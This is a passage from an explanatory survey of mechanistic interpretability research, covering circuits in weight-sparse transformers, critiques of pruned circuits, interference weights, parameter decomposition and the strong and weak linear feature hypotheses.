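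If the tokens' score exceeds the sink's by x = 100 × (depth signal − 0.15), the tokens' share of attention is 1/(1 + e^−x).

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth signal | Share of attention | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.993 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | Below 0.001 | 1 (wrong) |
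| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.993 | 2 (wrong) |

The average is right for short lists but wrong in two predictable situations. In a long list, the other tokens dilute the brackets. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, while one in 10 tokens gives 0.1, so the nested list looks less nested than the flat one. A stray opening bracket earlier in the code raises the average and makes a list look more deeply nested than it is.

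Gao and colleagues tested both predictions. When they put a comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they made nested lists longer, the unpruned model began to close them with one bracket. These failures tracked the strength of the depth channel, which fell as the list grew. This is better evidence for the circuit than its low loss after pruning, because the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs they hadn't used to find it.

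Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, so the weakness is not unique to sparse training. The researchers did not trace the cause in dense models, which may average over brackets in the same way or fail for some other reason.

The description above simplifies the model. A head in layer 3 also writes to the depth channel, in nearly the same pattern as the layer 2 head. Removing its contribution raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token, while replacing that contribution with a scaled copy of the layer 2 signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The researchers concluded that the layer 3 head mostly amplifies the signal, so they dropped it from the circuit and scaled up the layer 2 signal. They warn that using such rescaling freely can hide superposition. In all, they left 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons out of the simplified account.

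### Information in the size of an activation

A low activation in the depth channel means a flat list, whereas in many SAE features a low activation is weak evidence that the feature's concept is present. A researcher who treated everything below half the maximum as noise could not tell a flat list from no list.

Gao and colleagues measured how common such coding is by choosing a cutoff for each node in a circuit, then replacing activations below it with a typical low value and those above it with a typical high value. The models could still do many of the tasks, though the results were noisy. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights generally performed better. Allowing more nonzero weights also helped, but this makes circuits larger. A model can therefore have compact circuits whose features are harder to describe as on or off.

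The change did not work for some nodes, but they were still easy to understand. One node in the bracket circuit takes three values, for code outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. The values of other nodes increase steadily through the text, which makes an attention head attend more to recent tokens. Listing the texts on which such features are active does not fully explain them, because it leaves out why they are more active on some texts than on others.

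### Remembering the type of a variable

In the third task, a variable called `current` begins as either an empty set or an empty string. The variable appears again some lines later, and the next token should be `.add` if it is a set or `+=` if it is a string.

The circuit works in two steps. In the line `current = set()`, near the start of the code, a head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens and copies the embedding of `current` to the position of `set()`. That position now holds both the variable's type and its name. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query, attends to the `set()` position, where the name matches, and copies the type to the later position.

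This closely resembles the induction circuit, except that the model uses the attended token, `set()`, to predict `.add` instead of repeating it.

The task also shows why Gao and colleagues preferred mean ablation to activation patching between two prompts. In another version of the task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, but the name differs between pairs. Copying activity from one prompt to the other leaves the name unchanged, so the part of the circuit that carries the name would seem to have no effect. Mean ablation removes the name, which reveals that part. In early experiments, patching gave good scores more easily, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

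The seven attention channels of this circuit have 100 edges to the rest of the network, and the six channels of the bracket circuit have 283. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace either circuit without data from the task.

### Costs and remaining mixtures

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, because graphics processors are built to multiply large solid blocks of numbers and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones.

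They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with linear maps called bridges to translate activity between them. For a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel as if the string had opened with a single quote, then translated the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel that marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except" raised the probability of a colon by a smaller amount. This suggests that dense models have usable counterparts of these features. However, this sparse model was trained to match the dense one, so the result may not extend to sparse models trained alone.

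Many nodes in the sparse models still take part in several unrelated computations, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026) estimated the extent of this mixing by examining individual weights, without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text.

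Suppose removing a weight raises the loss, restoring it only where the rule applies reverses 80% of the increase, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply reverses 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable if its rule reliably scored at least 0.75 on ten new samples of text and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

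| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, same design and stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights in the MLP layers. The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they differ only in sparsity. Sparse training made weights about six times as likely to pass, but most still had no short rule that covered their effect. The share that passed was higher among the weights that mattered most to the loss, at roughly a quarter in the sparse models.

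### Readable circuits that the model does not use

When a circuit with very few nodes passes a sufficiency test, the result may depend as much on the search that found the circuit as on the model. Drori examined this possibility in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a replication with sparse and dense models trained on simple stories. The three tasks were to match "he" or "she" to a name, choose "him" or "her" in sentences with two people, and end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

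The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so the advantage of sparse models does not come only from counting edges. Drori also found four signs that the circuits did not show what the model was doing, even though they looked easy to interpret.

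First, pruning succeeded on a nonsensical task. Drori changed the correct answers so that a sentence with a male name should continue with "is" and one with a female name with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. That is more than the roughly 10 nodes the real pronoun task needed for a similar loss, but there was no reason for the model to contain such a circuit at all.

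Second, a circuit could lack an attention pattern that the model used. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head had no query or key nodes, so it attended equally to every token. It still worked because its remaining value nodes were active almost only on names, so averaging them over the whole sentence picked up little else.

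Third, pruning changed the meaning of some nodes. A node in the first layer was positive on male names in the full model, but negative on female names in the circuit. Another node separated questions from statements only after pruning.

The fourth sign is that pruned circuits can fail on new inputs. In the task with two people, "him" or "her" should match the first name. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. This shortcut fails when both people have the same gender. One full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it was not relying on the shortcut. Drori pruned that model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near 0 on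 same-gender sentences.

Layer normalisation partly explains this, because it divides the residual stream by its size before the model computes the logits. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the correct token, and the size of the stream is 10. After the division, the signal is 5/10, or 0.5. A circuit with only two of these nodes adds 1, but if pruning has also reduced the size of the stream to 2, the signal is again 0.5. The circuit then matches the whole model even though it contains only a fifth of the nodes that contribute to the signal.

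When Drori held the normalisation divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Circuits from the larger of two models then generalised better to people of the same gender, but circuits from the smaller model generalised worse, so normalisation is not the only problem. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports the same amplification in image models. Without a correction, circuits in the sparsest model looked smaller relative to those in denser models, so the rescaling can bias comparisons between sparse and dense models.

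Pruning can also keep a node while removing another that normally cancels it. If two nodes contribute +3 and −3 to a logit, they have no net effect in the full model, but a circuit can keep only the first and raise the logit by 3. A reply to Drori's post suggests testing a circuit against an adversary that turns back on the subset of removed nodes that does the most damage. A circuit that relied on the −3 node being absent would fail this test.

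Drori set inactive nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits; with averages, the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had argued that putting a model in an unusual state should hurt a circuit far more often than it helps. This argument is reasonable for nodes chosen at random but weaker when an optimiser searches for the exceptions, and they ran 256 pruning jobs to tune the settings for each pair of model and task.

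They also acknowledge that mean ablation is not a full test. A stricter test would replace each node outside the circuit with values it takes on other texts, and would swap any two values inside the circuit that supposedly mean the same thing. In early experiments, the first requirement was much harder for circuits to meet than mean ablation, and the circuits for only some tasks met the second.

Drori's findings cast more doubt on the 16-fold figure than on the bracket circuit. The figure is based entirely on pruned models, and no one has recomputed it with a method that passes Drori's tests. The bracket circuit also has support from the unpruned model, where the predictions about long lists held and the depth channel weakened as expected. Drori criticizes the pruning method and does not settle whether sparse training makes models easier to understand.

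Sparse models can also have backup routes, as GPT-2 small does for names. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) searched for circuits of up to 50 neurons behind 16 predictions in simple stories. With 20 neurons, 14 of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the correct token's probability, but removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some words, a small circuit was enough to reproduce the prediction, but the model kept most of the word's probability without it, presumably by using another route.

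### Parentheses in ordinary models

Ordinary models have many such routes, which often produce conflicting predictions for brackets. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied seven dense models on code such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs three closing parentheses. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama 2, CodeLlama and Pythia models with about seven billion parameters. Each model's vocabulary has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model has to choose the right one.

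All seven models were perfect when the code needed one or two parentheses. Most did badly with three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four.

Rai and colleagues looked only at what each attention head and MLP neuron adds directly to the logits at the last position. They counted a head or neuron as correct on a prompt if it raised the right token's logit at least as much as those of the other three tokens, and as accurate on a task if it was correct on at least 70% of the prompts.

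| Model | Heads accurate on one task | Heads accurate on several | Neurons accurate on one task | Neurons accurate on several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11 | 1 | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 38 | 4 | 626 | 3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 27 | 7 | 852 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 4 | 1,893 | 2 |

The paper assigns the few parts that work on several tasks to sound mechanisms and the rest to faulty ones. One head in CodeLlama was almost always right on all four tasks, while the whole model averaged 96% accuracy, so the model sometimes gave a wrong answer when this head was right.

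This task is hard for neurons because each one writes a fixed vector, and the text changes only the vector's multiplier. One CodeLlama neuron's vector favours both three and four parentheses over one. Its multiplier averaged −1.04 when the code needed one parenthesis and 1.29 when it needed four. The neuron can therefore separate one from four, but it can't promote four without also promoting three. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion. Most heads and neurons were unselective in this way, and none was both active on the right prompts and inactive on the wrong ones.

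Many weak contributions can outweigh a strong correct one. Suppose the correct token is four closing parentheses, and an attention head that works correctly adds 2 to its logit and nothing to the logit for three. If ten neurons each add 0.2 to the logit for four and 0.5 to the logit for three, these contributions total 5 for the wrong token and 4 for the correct one.

| | Four parentheses (correct) | Three parentheses |
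|---|---|---|
| Sound head | 2 | 0 |
| Ten neurons together | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 5 |
| Total with the head doubled | 6 | 5 |

The wrong token scores 1 higher than the right one, even though the head contributes far more to the right token than any single neuron does to the wrong one. Doubling the head's contribution makes the right token score higher.

Rai and colleagues did much the same to the real models. They ranked the heads by how many tasks they worked on and how selective they were, then multiplied the outputs of the top-ranked heads by between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% on the tasks with three and four parentheses. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every task, except GPT-2 small with four parentheses. Strengthening neurons did little, particularly in the smaller models.

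Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to performance on HumanEval, a standard programming test. Llama 2's score rose from 11.6% to 17.1%, while the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia changed by less than one point. The same method had mixed results in arithmetic. It raised Pythia's accuracy at multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7%, but GPT-2 XL still could not add.

A head's importance to a circuit poorly predicted whether strengthening it would help. When the researchers ranked heads by activation patching instead, the smaller GPT-2 models did not improve at closing four parentheses. In GPT-2 medium, strengthening ten well-chosen heads gave about 100% accuracy, but strengthening five more, which the circuit used at earlier token positions, reduced it to 4%. Those five heads supply information that later parts of the circuit need, and amplifying it apparently disrupts those parts.

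In Pythia, two sets of four heads with no head in common each raised accuracy to about 100%, so a small circuit could easily omit one of the sets. A circuit can also combine mechanisms that are separate in the model. In their later study of data-driven circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts about which object is in which box. A search on the mixture returned one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. The circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box task, so the model handles the two tasks differently, but the combined circuit's scores did not show this.

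The parentheses experiment is good evidence that the models contain parts that can give the right answer, but weaker evidence that faulty parts cause the mistakes, because the researchers strengthened the reliable heads without weakening the unreliable ones. Their prompts also followed four fixed templates that differed only in a number, which they say may have exaggerated the effect. A head that seems to count parentheses could be responding to some other regularity in those templates. The account also doesn't explain the result for GPT-2 small. Like GPT-2 medium, it has one head that is accurate with four parentheses, and its heads are about as selective, but strengthening them did not bring its accuracy near 100%.

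## Which weights matter in a one-layer and a four-layer model

Training with sparse weights removes most of a model's connections before anyone looks for a circuit. An ordinary model keeps all its connections, so researchers who want to read its circuits from the weights must first find which connections matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) scores the connections of a one-layer model by their effect on its predictions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, Goodfire, 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer model into simpler pieces and measures which pieces each prediction needs.

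### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

The one-layer model has four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens. Turner and colleagues left out layer normalisation, so every direct connection in the model is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP neurons with the 4,096 features of a transcoder, because neurons are often polysemantic. They added the transcoder's error back separately and did not score it.

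The direct connections, or virtual weights, run between the 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), the 4,096 features and the 4,096 logits. Writing out a number for every pair gives six groups:

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
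| Input to feature, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, for each head's attention scores | 104.9 million |

The connections total about 331 million, over 100 times the model's 2.9 million parameters, so training can't set each one separately. For example, the 16.8 million connections that run directly from a token to a logit come from two matrices with about a million numbers each.

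Some connections are by-products of others. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the model has learned that "utions" often follows "sol". The token "sol" writes (0.6, 0.8) to the stream, and the logit of "utions" reads the stream with weights (3, 4), so "sol" raises that logit by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. If "IN" writes (1, 0), it raises the same logit by 3, even if "utions" never follows "IN".

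Sparse training is meant to avoid interference weights, which are by-products that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that these weights are the main reason researchers at Anthropic turned to attribution graphs for single prompts. In that earlier work, they trained an artificial network to copy a known circuit and found that a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to that circuit. For a model trained on text, there is no known circuit to check the weights against.

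### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether or not the effect improves them:

effectiveness = ½ E[aᵀFa], where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The vector a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, p contains the model's probabilities for the next token, diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal, and E is the average over a large amount of text. The product aᵀFa is the variance of the additions when each token counts in proportion to its probability. If a weight adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities don't change. The formula estimates how much the model's predictions with and without the weight differ, as measured by the KL divergence.

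For a weight that affects only one logit, the score at a single position is

½ · p(1 − p) · a²

Adding 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores ½ × 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 25, or about 0.001. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 scores ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 × 1, or about 0.1. The smaller addition is more than 80 times as effective because its token already had a much higher probability. The exact KL divergences are 0.0004 and 0.09, so the estimate is too high for the large addition but ranks the two correctly.

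Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the researchers remove the weight. It is positive if the loss rises and negative if the loss falls. For a weight that adds a to one logit, the change at a single position is

ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᵃ)), plus a if that token comes next

Suppose a weight adds 1 to a token's logit, which raises the token's probability from 0.14 to 0.3. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 when that token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 when another token does. If these values are typical, the weight lowers the average loss as long as the token comes next more than 21% of the time.

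Most weights likewise help on some tokens and hurt on others, so establishing which effect is larger takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much more computation for weights that do not feed directly into a logit, so for an overall picture they measured it on a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens.

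### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". Three routes contribute to the logits after "IN": the direct route from the current token and its position, the route through attention and the route through the MLP layer. The highest-scoring token is " Mrs" for the direct route, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP layer. The model predicts "E" because all three routes give it a fairly high score.

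The largest direct connection from the token "IN" leads to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection worsens the prediction whenever it has any effect. The effect is small because the other routes lower the score of "utions" enough to keep it improbable. The connection's effectiveness is about 1,000 times lower than that of the most effective connections from "IN".

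"T" ranks first and "E" second when the connections are ranked by effectiveness, and the next few tokens are also plausible endings in capitals. This is good evidence that a large weight can be pure interference. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly trained transcoder can't explain the large weight.

A feature's largest weights can be helpful or misleading. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest connections lead to the Chinese full stop and to the first bytes of Chinese characters. These connections are helpful, so ranking them by effectiveness hardly changes the order. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest connections lead to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, though some harmful connections remain among the helpful ones.

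Negative weights can matter as much as positive ones. A third feature fires on line breaks in blocks of declarations in languages such as Java. Its largest positive inputs come directly from token positions, but attention supplies position inputs that almost exactly cancel them. The newline token itself has only a weak positive connection, while other whitespace tokens have strongly negative ones. The most effective connections explain the feature better. Attention detects the block of code and pushes the feature towards firing on all whitespace, and the negative connections stop it from firing on anything except a line break.

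### How many connections the model needs

Turner and colleagues selected 1,111 weights that covered the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective ones had almost no effect on the loss. Moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones, so effectiveness can't distinguish the two in that range. The most effective weights were all helpful, so a very effective weight is probably helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

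The researchers then removed weights from the least effective upwards and measured the loss on new text:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The full model's loss is 3.38, while guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 8.32. Removing 85% of the virtual weights therefore loses about 1.4% of the model's improvement over uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage at every level of removal. The 50 million weights that remain are still about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the original has parameters, made the model's predictions much worse.

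Better scores would probably not solve this problem, because many of the remaining weights do help. In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive helpfulness on average, though most helped very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of all virtual weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total help, and that 13.6%, or 45 million, provide 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they may be wrong when many are removed at once.

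Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense in this basis, meaning that describing it with single tokens and these features takes too many connections to read. A different choice of units might need fewer. If the model treats all French word endings alike, for instance, one connection from "French ending" could replace thousands from individual tokens. The transcoder also has some polysemantic features that a better transcoder might avoid. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped after about 98 million tokens, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful connections.

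### Splitting the weights into pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues let training choose the units, and they made those units out of the weights themselves. This approach is called parameter decomposition. Their transformer has 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million lie outside the embedding. Each of its four layers has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices, and the method writes each matrix as a sum of pieces:

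W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it reads from one direction v and writes to one direction u. Given an input x, the piece computes v·x, which measures how much of v the input contains, and outputs u multiplied by that number. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the pieces can separate computations that the model stores in superposition.

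A matrix can be split in many ways, so Bushnaq and colleagues trained the pieces to meet four aims. The pieces should add up to the original matrix, with a small remainder. As few of them as possible should be necessary for any one prediction. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the model's output unchanged. Each piece should be simple, so training penalises pieces that are necessary on many tokens.

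At each token position, a second network estimates how necessary each piece is and assigns it a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a number m, called a mask, between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, one with 0.3 may shrink to as little as 30% of its size, and one with 0 may disappear. Some masks are random, while others come from an adversarial search for the values that change the output most. Training penalises both changes in the output and high importances, so a piece receives a high importance only if the output depends on it.

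The adversary makes this test much stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. If two pieces cancel each other, the adversary can remove just one, so the method has to treat both as important. A reply to Drori's post suggested a similar test for pruned circuits, but here that kind of test is part of training.

The same requirement discourages pieces that merely memorise the training text. If a decomposition had a separate piece for each text and relied on that piece alone, the masks would leave pieces for other texts partly switched on, and these would spoil the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of features used by transcoders grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

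The main decomposition started with 38,912 pieces and ended up using about 10,000. Only about 205 of these, or 2.1%, have an importance above zero at a typical position, so the explanation of a single prediction is much shorter than that of the whole model. Each piece contains 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the roughly 10,000 pieces together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the 28 million weights they describe.

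### Pieces that are active but unimportant

A piece can respond strongly to an input without affecting the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish its causal importance from its activation, which they define as

activation = ‖u‖ (v·x)

where ‖u‖ is the length of the writing direction.

One piece in the model's second attention layer shows the difference between activation and importance. It helps to form queries and has high activation on most forms of "to be" and on related verbs such as "seems". It is usually important in "there is" or "it seems", but usually not in "she is", even though its activation is high there too. A query affects attention only if it matches a key, and this piece matches two key pieces that respond mainly to "it" and "there", so it usually has nothing to match after "she".

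Low importances were mostly noise. To test how coherent the pieces were, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Its accuracy improved greatly when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, and the pieces then scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders. Dropping these low importances raised the studied model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

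### What the unimportant pieces do together

Other ways of masking the pieces had larger effects on the loss. For each result, the last column shows what percentage of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| What the researchers kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
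| All pieces, with the less important ones randomly reduced | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing every piece with an importance of zero raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, which means the model typically gives the correct token about 20% less probability. The removed pieces are therefore of some use as a group. The damage looks worse in the last column because the loss falls slowly late in training.

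The adversary can do far more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives 67.2. A long enough search can therefore find a set of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal ruins the predictions.

Interference may account for part of this. If 500 unimportant pieces each add 0.01 to a logit and another 500 each subtract 0.01, removing all 1,000 leaves the logit unchanged, and removing a random half typically changes it by about 0.16. An adversary that removes only the positive ones lowers it by 5. No ordinary text would produce that pattern, so Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition doesn't need to survive every attack. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they think their method should achieve more than it does.

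When the researchers replaced all four MLP layers, these pieces raised the loss less than standard transcoders with the same number of active units. The pieces no longer had a clear advantage when both methods were trained for the same objective.

### Predicting "her" after "The princess lost"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched in two ways for the pieces behind this prediction. They found 150 pieces when the probability had to stay high under random and adversarial masks, and six when it only had to stay high with all the other pieces removed.

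| Mask | Circuit of 150 pieces | Circuit of 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Everything else randomly reduced | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two routes. Four of the pieces carry information from "princess" through the first MLP layer and the last attention layer to the position of "lost", where they raise the score of "her". When the researchers removed the last of these four from the original model, the model's top prediction became "his". The other two pieces respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. These two routes also have the largest effects in the circuit of 150.

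The small circuit is easy to understand and predicts "her" after "The lady lost". But it overshoots the full model, as the name circuit in GPT-2 small does in some tests. This happens because the small circuit leaves out the pieces that suppress competing predictions. Even the circuit of 150 is incomplete, since the adversary still lowers the probability to 0.443.

A bracket task gives more direct evidence that the simpler search can mislead. After `< u , v`, the model gives `>` a probability of 0.547. In the original model, removing the pieces that write the second attention layer's output at `v` lowers this to 0.015. Removing them from the circuit leaves the probability near 1 when everything outside the circuit is absent, but under adversarial masks it falls to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015.

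A single behaviour can also be spread across several attention heads. In the second attention layer, one query piece and one key piece are important on almost every token. Together they direct attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing their interaction eliminates most of that attention. A previous-token head like the one in the induction circuit may therefore be only the most visible part of a mechanism that several heads share.

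### Changing the model's emoticons

If a piece has a single job, editing it should change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its writing direction u with a new one:

W′ = W + (u_new − u)vᵀ

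They chose the new direction to raise the logit of "o" whenever the piece is active on an emoticon, so that the model would predict ":o" instead of ":)". The edit worked, but it also changed some other predictions.

The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the edit did. The edit needed no training examples of its own, but the researchers describe this task as a favourable case, which they picked because parts of the model seemed to do only that task.

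It is doubtful that the method works in larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes an alternative, reports that the pieces the method finds in those models are uninterpretable and poor for editing.

### Two meanings of a weak weight

Turner and colleagues call a connection ineffective if removing it alone barely changes the model's predictions, averaged over a large amount of text. A connection that has an effect of 0.1 on one token in 1,000 therefore ranks equal to one that has an effect of 0.0001 on every token. Bushnaq and colleagues judge each piece separately at each position, so a piece that matters on only one token in 1,000 can have an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else.

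The two approaches also treat backup mechanisms differently. Turner and colleagues score connections one at a time, so two connections that can replace each other both look weak, as the name movers did in GPT-2 small. The training used by Bushnaq and colleagues has to mark at least one as important, because otherwise the adversary would remove both.

Only helpfulness distinguishes good effects from bad ones. Causal importance depends on whether a piece is needed to reproduce the model's own output, including its mistakes. If the connection from "IN" to "utions" were strong enough to change the prediction, a faithful decomposition would have to keep it.

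## The weak and strong feature hypotheses

"Weak" and "strong" also name two versions of the claim that neural networks in general represent features, the variables they use, as directions in their activity. Lewis Smith (2024) separated the two in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* because researchers often made the claim without saying how many features it covered. The weak version applies it to some or many features, while the strong version applies it to all or the vast majority, so that the network's computation consists almost entirely of operations on such directions.

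Neither version requires the directions to mean anything to people. Smith treats that as a further assumption, monosemanticity, under which each direction has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. A network could compute entirely with directions that nobody can name, or it could store familiar concepts in some other form. Only the strong version and monosemanticity together imply that a long enough list of labelled features would describe the whole model. Some researchers have proposed checking a model's safety by going through such a list.

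### The case for the strong version

The toy models of superposition answered the obvious objection that a layer has too few dimensions to give every variable a direction. The architecture also favours directions, because neural networks have many linear layers, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, and a later layer can read a direction with a single dot product. The toy models also led researchers to expect that SAEs would find interpretable features in real models. SAEs did find them, and Smith counts this as a success for the theory.

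Smith also reads a diagram that Olah and colleagues published in July 2024 as a statement of the strong feature hypothesis. Researchers at Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million features and suspected that the model had orders of magnitude more. One reason to think so is that models can reproduce facts for which nobody has found a feature. Smith thinks this inference holds only if a model must have a direction for everything it has learned, which is the point in dispute. Olah has also proposed a definition of linear representation that is not limited to single directions.

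### What would count against each version

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, all but 16 of them from 2024 or later. Many assume the hypothesis to justify their methods. The survey restates Smith's weak and strong versions as claims about "some" and "all" features. Under this wording, one clear direction is enough to establish the weak version. A single exception would refute the strong version, whereas Smith's wording, "vast majority", allows a few.

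The weak version is hard to refute because it is such a modest claim. Smith later conceded that the evidence he had in mind showed only that one can often find variables stored as directions. Such findings may not apply to other variables. In two models with six to seven billion parameters, researchers found a linear form for relations that appear often in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

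The strong version is easier to refute, but failing to find a direction is not enough to do so. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for the wrong variable, the color of each piece, and a linear read-out could tell black pieces from white ones only 62% to 75% of the time. A linear read-out could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's 99% of the time. Suppose a direction has the value +1 for the current player's pieces and −1 for the opponent's. A black piece then has the value +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, so this direction can't identify black pieces in general.

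Interventions have a related problem. To swap a variable between two runs, researchers need a map from the model's activity to its variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), nonlinear maps gave near-perfect results throughout training, while the scores of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely, though they sometimes exceeded it. A flexible map may therefore do part of the task itself, so a test that allows any map is too easy to pass. Allowing only linear maps assumes that the model encodes its variables linearly, which is part of what the test is meant to establish.

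### A loop counter and nine coloured shapes

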